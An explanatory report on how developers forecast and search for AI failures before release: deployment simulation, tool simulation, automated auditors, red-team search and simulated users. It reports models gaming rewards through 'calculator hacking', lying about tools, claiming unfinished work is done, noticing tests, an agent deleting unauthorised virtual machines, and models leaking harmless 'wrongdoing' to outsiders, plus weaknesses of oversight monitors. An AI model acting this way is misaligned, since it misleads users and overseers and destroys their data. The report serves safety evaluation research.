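The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 come from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer.

OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details. It excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, and use through the API, the interface for outside developers. For technical reasons, it also excluded every conversation with an attached file. The rates therefore cover a large share of ChatGPT use but miss bad answers about uploaded files, such as contracts or spreadsheets. People who choose Temporary Chats or refuse to share their data may also discuss more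 sensitive topics.

GPT-5 Thinking served as the judge and looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine include inventing tool results, claiming that unfinished work is done, and asking for needless confirmation.

### Predicting which failures will become more common

OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content, Challenging Prompts, also uses real conversations, but only ones in which earlier models had failed. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test do not represent those in average traffic. GPT-5.1 broke the harassment rules in 29% of its answers to the test's harassment prompts and in 0.07% of its replies to ordinary users.

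Williams and colleagues tested whether deployment simulation and hard prompts could predict if a new model would be better or worse than the last. They compared the two methods on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, 27 cases in all. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those 13, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

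The two methods disagreed in only five of these cases, and simulation was right in all five. Three of them concern extremism, where no model had failed any of the hard prompts. The hard prompts therefore predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those three cases, simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. In the 14 cases where the rate changed less, simulation was right in 8 and the hard prompts in 9. Simulation's advantage for large changes is plausible, since a uniform sample of traffic should reflect traffic better than a collection of old failures, but the evidence for it comes from only a handful of cases.

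Simulation also works for behaviours that have no set of hard prompts. Over all 20 kinds, it predicted 84% of the large changes correctly.

### Predicting how often they will happen

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times across all the forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91. This somewhat overstates how well the method works, because some of the 20 behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that roughly separated the common ones from the rare ones would correlate well with the real rates.

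A harder test compares the forecasts with the assumption that the new model will behave just like the old one. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, all per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
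| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what the model's own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools correctly predicted that the rate would triple. For calculator hacking, comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's real rate would have suggested a steep fall, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

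Simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, about what chance would give. It did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 (8 of 11) and worse where they hadn't (3 of 9). When rates barely change, a forecast with some random error will nearly always be less accurate than assuming no change. But developers don't know before release which behaviours will change.

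The researchers had registered a formal comparison in advance. It scores each forecast by how improbable that forecast makes the number of flags that the judge later finds. For $K$ flags in $N$ replies and a forecast rate $p$, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big(K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big),$$

and lower is better. Averaged over the 20 behaviours, the no-change assumption did slightly better ($p$ = 0.66 in a one-sided test of whether simulation was the more accurate). If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to simulation would turn up about two times in three.

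Common behaviours dominate this score. Simulation gained a great deal on lying about tools, lost about as much on facts the model doubted, and lost more on calculator hacking. The other 17 behaviours nearly cancel out. The result is therefore weak evidence about the rarer failures, for which the sample was too small to separate the methods anyway. Calculator hacking doesn't fully explain simulation's loss, because the no-change assumption would still have been marginally ahead without it.

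### How blind the forecasts were

The results for the earlier models are retrospective, since the researchers ran those simulations after the models had been in use. For GPT-5.4, they planned to make their forecasts before its release, and they registered them on 6 March 2026. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, which changed the forecasts, and registered the new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

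The April forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcome, but they weren't available to anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4. After seeing the outcome, the team found two mistakes in its comparisons, and correcting each one made the method compared with simulation look more accurate. One mistake was in the estimates from the hard prompts. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of stating doubted facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look much worse than it was.

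| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Closer than "no change" | Closer than the hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 ($p$ = 0.64) | 7 of 9 ($p$ = 0.13) |
| 20 April, with the improved simulation | 12 of 20 ($p$ = 0.20) | 8 of 9 ($p$ = 0.006) |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 ($p$ = 0.66) | 6 of 9 ($p$ = 0.047) |

Williams and colleagues report all three versions and say nobody should treat the last figure as confirmation, even though it falls below the usual 5% threshold. The forecasts made before the release did not convincingly beat either rival.

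### Calculator hacking and the search for new failures

GPT-5.1 was the first model to use its browser as a calculator and present this as a search. OpenAI classes this behaviour, called calculator hacking, as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Presumably training had favoured answers that used search, and a pointless search was rewarded as much as a useful one. The user may well get the right number, but is misled into thinking it came from a source, and has little reason to complain.

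After GPT-5.1's release, the researchers replayed GPT-5's conversations using GPT-5.1 and ran their automated audit on the new replies. If they had done this before the release, they would have found calculator hacking. The behaviour was new with GPT-5.1, so it must have come from the model and not from the old conversations. Sheahan and Carroll also found calculator hacking when GPT-5.1 answered conversations from WildChat, at about the rate later seen in ChatGPT.

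This evidence is encouraging but thin. It covers one common behaviour, which had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in these deployments, and OpenAI already knew about it when it ran the test.

For GPT-5.4, the team audited 700,000 real conversations after release and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They had registered the claim that no new kind would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, assuming they would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in the audit. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 contains 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is about 0.5%. If there were up to ten new kinds, the chance of missing at least one would be up to about 5%.

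The weak point is the assumption that ten cases are enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a direct test of a similar monitor, which reads the work of coding agents and grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The testers took real cases and deleted the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, so that no listed category covered the failure. The monitor still gave 95% of the grade 3 cases at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3. OpenAI staff mainly read cases graded 3 or 4, so most of these would have gone unread. OpenAI says it is adding a stage that picks out unusual cases with lower grades.

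The audit is also limited to misalignment. GPT-5.1 introduced a verbal tic, the goblins, as well as calculator hacking, but the tic isn't on OpenAI's list of 20 misbehaviours and isn't obviously a new kind of misbehaviour. General flattery, the fault of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, isn't on the list either. A replay would have produced plenty of flattering replies, but somebody would still have had to see them as a problem.

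### Where the errors come from

A forecast can go wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. The researchers separated the two by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ for the rate when it answers prefixes from its own, and $r(5.4)$ for the real rate after release. Then

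$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The left side is the forecast's error. In the first fraction on the right, the model and the environment stay the same and only the prefixes differ. In the second, the prefixes come from the same traffic and only the environment differs. The two errors can offset each other. If old prefixes doubled the rate and a poor environment halved it, the forecast would look perfect.

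The simulated environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the simulation accounted for at least a factor of eight in the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. That makes sense, because calculator hacking is the misuse of a tool. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they sampled replies through different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, a problem they have since fixed.

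In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suspects that removing personal details leads to false alarms for fabricated facts, and that it may affect two models differently.

The modest effect of old prefixes also bears on the objection that conversations replayed from one model would have gone differently with the new one. GPT-5.4's own traffic contains its earlier replies and users' reactions to them. Using that traffic instead of GPT-5.2's conversations never changed a rate by much more than a factor of 2.5. But this comparison averages over mostly ordinary chats and involves two similar models. The rate of a failure confined to very long conversations could change far more without affecting the average much.

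The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the system prompt. The researchers had sampled from a long period to get a wide range of conversations, but now think the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts.

### Does the model notice that it is a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test will look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model each finished transcript and asked whether the transcript came from real use or from a test. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that this was a test of the model's alignment, and for "metagaming",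 which is any reasoning about how somebody might grade or oversee the answer.

| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29% |
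| AIME (competition maths) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Two more of OpenAI's standard tests, both private, scored about 99% or more in the first column. The signs of a test were mostly obvious, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file named "solution.py". When the copy mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with homework.

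The comparison favours simulation in one respect, because it leaves out the Challenging Prompts, which also come from real traffic. OpenAI says that tests of that sort don't have this problem. The simulation also used GPT-5.2 to replay its own conversations. A new model might notice more when it receives a history in another model's style.

The chain of thought mentioned an alignment test less often in the simulation than in reality (about 21 cases against 54, in samples of 300,000). A reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models suspect a test when tools return errors or a file changes unexpectedly. A simulation with fewer working tools and files would have fewer such surprises, so the lower figure may be a sign that the simulation copies reality imperfectly.

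### Simulated tools for coding agents

A chat reply may need one web search, but a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each can depend on files, servers and earlier results that have since changed or disappeared. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would solve that problem, but the model could then delete real data or leak a real password, which is the kind of harm the test was meant to detect.

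OpenAI's answer is tool simulation, in which a second language model makes up what each tool would have returned. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. They gave the simulating model four aids:

- a record of the original task, so that an identical call gets an identical result, including any errors
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where it can run commands
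- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared prefix followed by two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might have identified more of the simulated turns. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and newer models writing the replies, the judge picked the simulated version about 42% of the time.

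A model may recognize a simulation as a test even when a judge can barely distinguish it from real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and OpenAI puts more weight on the finding that the judge did little better than guessing. Still, the match is much less close than it was for ChatGPT. Astra's 9.6% is also well below the 41–51% of samples in which it voiced such awareness in artificial scenarios built by Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception.

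In the replay, the monitor gave 34 of Astra's attempts a grade of 3 or higher, and 73 of Sol's. Grade 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. The gap was slightly larger among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, so stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain it, though unstated awareness might. The monitor also relies on the chain of thought, and other tests in the same card found that Astra's reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's does, so some of the gap could be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

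OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a rough check on the simulation's predictions for Sol. The simulation predicted that Sol would take more grade 3 actions than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real work inside the company showed an increase of similar size. In one case, an employee had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking and deleted work on them, some of which may have been lost for good.

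### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's recent traffic, but anybody can download WildChat. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 answer 100,000 of its conversations and compared how often behaviours appeared with their real rates in ChatGPT. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show more of a given behaviour, they were right 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to settle a close comparison.

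Sheahan and Carroll added GPT-5 and an older model, o3, and found that 95% of the predictions from WildChat were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The failure rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so even a prediction that is off by a factor of ten gives some information about which failures are common.

Predictions based on WildChat were much less accurate for six behaviours linked to agents, such as lying about tools or promising to carry on working in the background. Errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the rest. A few very large errors must account for most of that gap, because so many predictions were within a factor of 11. WildChat contains little work with tools, so a model has few chances to misreport what it did. The predictions were also tested against ChatGPT traffic, and nobody has tested WildChat against a product like Codex.

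An outsider also usually can't read a leading model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error on the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the evidence is often a doubt that the model had but didn't mention.

Researchers can use WildChat to test models from different companies on the same conversations, and the resulting ranking largely agreed with that of Petri, an automated auditing tool. It is unknown whether WildChat results predict real failure rates for models from companies other than OpenAI. The dataset consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, and only OpenAI has published a comparison with private traffic.

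### What a replay cannot reach

OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's June 2025 volume, a failure at that rate would happen 13,000 times a day.

Detecting a change in how often a failure occurs takes many more conversations than detecting the failure itself. A developer who wants an 80% chance of recognising that a failure has become 1.5 times as common, at the usual 5% significance level, needs samples large enough to contain about 80 cases from the old model. That means about 160,000 replies from each model if the failure occurs in 50 of every 100,000 replies, and about 1.6 million if it occurs in 5 of every 100,000, as with unsafe help with self-harm. The studies of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 used 200,000 conversations each, so some of the changes being predicted in the rarest categories may have been noise.

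Sampling more conversations can reveal rarer failures, and mostly requires more computing time. Williams and colleagues also suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the oversampling, much as importance sampling does for single prompts. Both methods work only if the old traffic contains the contexts in which the new model fails.

People often use a new model differently from the previous one. When Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024, a replay of earlier chats would have included no requests to do so. Connecting a model to people's email or bank accounts would raise the same problem. Users also adapt more gradually. If a model gives better medical answers, people may bring it more serious symptoms, and if it is warmer, lonely people may talk to it for longer. A replay misses these changes because it reuses old messages.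 All the forecasts so far concern successive models in one series that people used in much the same way, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating them as evidence about a larger change between models.

### Published forecasts and outside access

OpenAI now publishes such forecasts in its system cards. In the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, it called the method "still experimental" and admitted that some estimates had significant biases. By July, the GPT-5.6 card included a forecast for each behaviour in ChatGPT. OpenAI predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5 (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%), about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. The simulation showed no calculator hacking. OpenAI flagged a change as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing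 many behaviours at once, so one or two of the changes could easily be due to chance.

The same card reports the error from the simulation itself, which OpenAI measured by replaying GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures cover only error from the simulated environment, not from any change in what users ask.

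A check after release would cover both, but OpenAI didn't do one for GPT-5.5. It had changed its simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible, and it promised to make one possible in future. In April, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would break the harassment policy in 56 of every 100,000 replies. In July, its forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, yet harassment wasn't among the significant changes from GPT-5.5. Most of that sixfold gap must therefore come from the method of measurement.

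The safety and alignment chapters of the September Astra card include the replay of internal coding tasks but no forecast of failure rates in ChatGPT. OpenAI cautions that the coding results are better evidence of risks inside the company than of what customers will encounter.

Outside assessors have had to work without the conversations. Williams and colleagues write that only developers have access to private production data, the strongest evidence of how a model will behave. Before Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model in its own simulated settings. Apollo had three days, and for two of them it made heavy use of a version with a visible chain of thought. The card doesn't mention either group having access to production conversations.

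Privacy is a good reason for OpenAI not to share those conversations, but an assessor could check a forecast without reading any. The assessor could write the judge's instructions before the release, and OpenAI could run them on its own servers before and after the release and share only the counts. The assessor would still have to trust OpenAI to draw the sample fairly and not to change the simulation between the two runs.

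## Searching for failures with red teams, simulated users and automated auditors

Replaying old conversations can't reveal failures in contexts those conversations don't contain. To find these failures, developers have to invent new contexts, watch how the model responds, and build on whatever makes it do worse.

Searching for failures means looking for a context where the chance of failure, $f_c$, is high. That context's share of real use, $u_c$, remains unknown, so a search doesn't give an estimate of the failure's prevalence, as a representative sample of conversations does.

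Suppose a model fails 20% of the time in a context that accounts for 1 in 10 million messages. A random sample would need about 150 million messages for a 95% chance of containing the failure. A tester who thinks of the context needs only 14 answers for the same chance. At ChatGPT's June 2025 volume, the failure would happen about 50 times a day. If the context were a thousand times rarer, the failure would happen about once every three weeks, but the tester's 14 answers would not show the difference.

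### Human red teams

Human red-teamers follow up whatever looks promising and judge the results themselves. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira describes a study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with language-model agents, sometimes benignly and sometimes adversarially. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and they could store files and run commands. The researchers documented eleven cases, including some in which agents obeyed people who weren't their owners.

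Failures like these can depend on memory, tools and several people at once, so a fixed list of prompts would probably miss them. But the eleven cases don't show how often such failures happen, because the researchers chose what to try and which cases to write up.

Around 2020, researchers trying to automate this work borrowed behavioural checklists from software testing, and by 2022 they were using one language model to write test questions for another. Newer tools can hold a whole conversation with the model being tested and adjust their questions based on its answers.

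### Automated auditors

Anthropic released Petri, an automated auditing tool, in October 2025. A tester writes a "seed instruction", a plain description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then makes a plan, writes the system prompt, plays the user, and invents any tools and their results. If a line of conversation reveals nothing useful, the auditor can go back and try a different message. A judge model scores each finished transcript for qualities such as deception, sycophancy and encouragement of delusions, and people read the most worrying ones.

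In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Some models, placed in fictional companies with broad freedom to act, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. They sometimes did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time and found that the behaviour depended heavily on how much freedom the system prompt gave the model and on whether the company's leaders were involved. They did not learn how often users would meet this behaviour.

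The scores don't measure that rate either. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors ran 181 seeds on each model and three judges scored every transcript. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because they depend on how many seeds could provoke a given behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". Adding twenty seeds that invite flattery would probably raise every model's average flattery score, even though the models hadn't changed.

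Making the scenarios more realistic can make the search less useful, because it may find fewer failures. Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a check on the auditor's messages, which roughly halved how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that some models had overlooked the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and among more mundane material. Real users' conversations are also full of mundane material, so the lower rate of drastic actions may be more realistic.

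Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. An add-on to the third version can run tests with a model's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it.

Once a search has found a failure, a companion tool can test for it across many invented scenarios. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe such a tool in *Bloom*. It takes a description of one behaviour, generates the scenarios, holds the conversations and reports the share in which the behaviour was clearly present. The researchers checked it on ten models, each instructed to show a particular quirk, and it distinguished nine from the ordinary versions. The exception was the model instructed to promote itself, because the ordinary model did so just as much.

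Bloom's percentage describes only Bloom's scenarios, and nobody knows the true rate to compare it with, so it still doesn't measure how common a behavior is in real use. The percentage also depends on which model plays the user. One quirk was obvious when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user but barely showed when GPT-5 did.

An unsuccessful search proves little unless the searcher is known to be good at finding faults. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested an AI investigator on a model in which other researchers had planted a hidden goal. The investigator identified the goal in only 13% of attempts, partly because it fixated on early guesses. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%. If a developer thinks there is an even chance that a model has such a goal, that chance falls only to about 47% after a single attempt finds nothing, and to about 37% after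 a pooled search finds nothing. The agent dates from around the release of Claude 4, so current ones may do better, but developers still need a measured success rate to do this calculation. A planted goal may also be easier or harder to find than a natural fault.

### Models that learn to write revealing prompts

An investigator model learns to write prompts that make another model show a described behaviour. Training rewards it whenever a prompt works. If the behaviour is rare, almost every prompt gets no reward, so the training signal doesn't distinguish prompts that came close from those that didn't. Without further constraints, the investigator may also converge on contrived text that no user would type.

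The non-profit research lab Transluce worked on both problems in 2025. According to its profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, it trained investigators to write realistic prompts in ordinary language for open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. It rewarded near misses by using a "propensity bound", a lower limit on how strongly a model tends towards the behaviour. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann explains that the bound relies on a separate proposal model and gives a smoother reward.

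The simplest bound of this kind resembles importance sampling. Let $P(y)$ be the tested model's probability of giving answer $y$, and let $Q$ be a proposal model that writes only answers showing the behaviour. The elicitation probability $p$ then satisfies

$$\log p \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\!\left[\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right].$$

This holds because $p$ is at least the average of $P(y)/Q(y)$ over answers from $Q$, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Suppose $Q$ gives ten bad answers equal probability, and the tested model would give each one with probability 1 in a million. The ratio is then 1 in 100,000 for every answer, so $p$ is at least that. A new prompt that makes each answer ten times as likely raises the bound tenfold. Ordinary sampling of a few hundred answers would probably show no failures for either prompt, so the investigator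 could not tell which prompt made failures more likely.

In July 2026, Transluce published *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour found by automated search in six recent open-weight models. Some patterns are dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm, while others are merely odd, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering an English question about a lifeboat in Russian. For each pattern, the researchers sampled many more answers to estimate how often it occurs. The rates range from about 1% of answers to nearly all, but they apply only to people who send the same prompts.

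Automated search also tends to exploit the judge's mistakes. For example, an early version of the judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. The researchers labelled examples by hand and revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched their labels. The catalogue covers only replies to a single message, so it can't include failures that build up over a long conversation.

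An exact prompt rarely predicts what the next user will type. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore search for whole categories of message. One model proposes a category, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, and another writes varied messages that fit it. A scoring model rates how badly the answers break a stated principle, and a filter removes messages that openly ask for bad behaviour. The search then concentrates on the categories with the worst answers.

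The researchers tried this on seven models and 12 principles. With the same number of messages, both search methods found categories where the models did worse than in those found by random sampling. The methods also found faults that depend on a combination of features. For example, questions about the future of technology were far more likely to produce talk of AI ruling humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. Because the categories are in plain language, a developer could count matching messages in a conversation log to estimate the missing $u_c$.

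Goodfire, an interpretability company, has tried to make rare faults appear more often without searching for prompts that trigger them. Its method compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after the last stage of training, then exaggerates the difference. Testers should need fewer samples to see a habit that came from this training. They still need to check how often the unaltered model shows it.

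### How realistic are simulated users?

Petri and many benchmarks use a language model to play the user. If that model behaves differently from real users, the test may miss failures that real users cause or run into.

Two teams replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, with real people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 shopping tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. Gul, Laban and colleagues (*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, 2026) studied ordinary chat, comparing simulators with users in WildChat. The table gives some of the differences between simulated and real users.

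| Measure | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Polite turns, Seshadri and colleagues | 19.9% | 39.2% |
| Turns with a question, Seshadri and colleagues | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| Polite turns, Zhou and colleagues | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Short turns, Zhou and colleagues | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Share of the request stated in the first message, Gul and colleagues | 56% | 70–77% (two assistant models) |

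Seshadri and colleagues found that people and simulators wrote messages of similar length, while *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports 9 words per turn for people and 55 for a standard simulator. Overall, though, simulated customers tend to be patient, polite and unusually clear. The person whose spreadsheet ChatGPT ruined hadn't made clear whether to delete cells or rows, and a typical simulator might well have specified which.

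In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people. Its success rate was 63.6% with people and as high as 77.8% with a simulator. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation overstated success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest. Part of this pattern is an artefact of how they classed the tasks. The hardest were those on which all five simulated runs had failed. Some of those runs must have failed by chance, so the success rate on these tasks was likely to rise with any new set of users.

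The average gap between simulated and real success rates was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7).

The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone in 49% of the simulated conversations but in only 24% of those with people, where users' misunderstandings and mistakes were the most common cause. A developer who relies on simulation will therefore see too few of the failures that start with a confused user.

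#### Disagreement and persistence

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' next messages with simulated ones in WildChat conversations where the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each.

Luna reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. It disputed 58% of the chatbot's endorsements that a judge considered mistaken, while real users disputed 12%. This sometimes meant arguing against the belief it was supposed to hold. That would be a serious flaw in a test for delusional conversations, because a simulated user who corrects the delusion stops the spiral the test is meant to study.

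A second GPT model, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 came closer to real users in how much more they pushed back when challenged, although all three pushed back too often overall. The exact figures are uncertain because language models supplied all the labels in this study and the chatbot's stance wasn't randomised, but Huang's advice to check each simulator separately doesn't depend on those figures.

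#### Writing the next message

How well a model answers questions is a poor guide to how well it plays the user. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (April 2026), Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle gave 11 open-weight models a question and its answer, then had them write the user's next message. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they often repeated the question or other earlier text. The largest Qwen3.5 model solved 96.8% of a set of school maths problems but almost never wrote a genuine follow-up to them. With random sampling, one smaller model in the family did so 22% of the time.

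This result is weaker evidence about simulators than it might seem. The models had no instructions to play a particular user and no goal to pursue, and Shekkizhar and colleagues say that simulation isn't their focus. Many people would also have nothing to add after a correct answer to a maths problem. But the result is consistent with other work. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better assistants make worse simulated users. Training teaches an assistant to be thorough and well organised, which users often aren't.

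Gul and colleagues trained a model, UserLM-2.0, to write like a user. During training, they used a detector to distinguish its messages from real ones, and kept retraining the detector so that the model couldn't succeed by exploiting a fixed weakness. UserLM-2.0 fooled at least one of three detectors in 71.8% of conversations, compared with 10.2% for the best ordinary assistant, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fooling one detector in three is a lenient standard, and the strictest detector gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 9.4% chance of being real, compared with 96.4% for real conversations.

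Instructions alone have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told a simulator how people tend to behave, which made some features of its behaviour more realistic but lowered its overall score. Generated personas worked better in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, raising the average overlap with human behaviour from 56% to 79% across 19 features.

#### Who judges the realism?

A language model acting as a judge may not notice that simulated users are unrealistic. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge scored simulated users higher than a reference set that included real ones, 0.85 to 0.77. The simulated conversations were longer, and the scoring rewarded steady progress and sensible follow-ups. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a judge told to rate how user-like each message was gave real WildChat messages an average of 4.07 and GPT-5's imitations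 2.94. A judge can evidently tell the two apart if its instructions define realism well. Human annotators in *TRACER* (2026) often recognised simulated users by what was missing, such as typos, fillers and unfinished sentences.

Simulators are still accurate enough to test whether a model can combine details that arrive over several turns. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports a manual check of 2,345 simulated messages, in which 98.6% of those meant to convey information did so correctly. A test of how a model copes with users who leave details out, misread the answer or give up needs a simulator that does these things about as often as people do.

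### Why Petri and WildChat rank models alike

Sheahan and Carroll found that Petri's invented scenarios and the short, mostly ordinary conversations in WildChat give almost the same ranking of models, although the two seem to have little in common. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, then had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of faults. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published chart of Petri scores. For those 11, the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.973, where 1 means an identical order, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models were ranked in the same order.

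Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. A broad safety factor may affect a model's behaviour both in everyday chat and in high-stakes situations, in which case cheap tests on ordinary conversations provide some evidence about much graver risks. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as invented facts and excessive compliance, even though its scenarios target deception and resistance to oversight. Petri would then still be a useful measure of general quality, but a good overall score would be weak evidence about the grave failures it was built to find.

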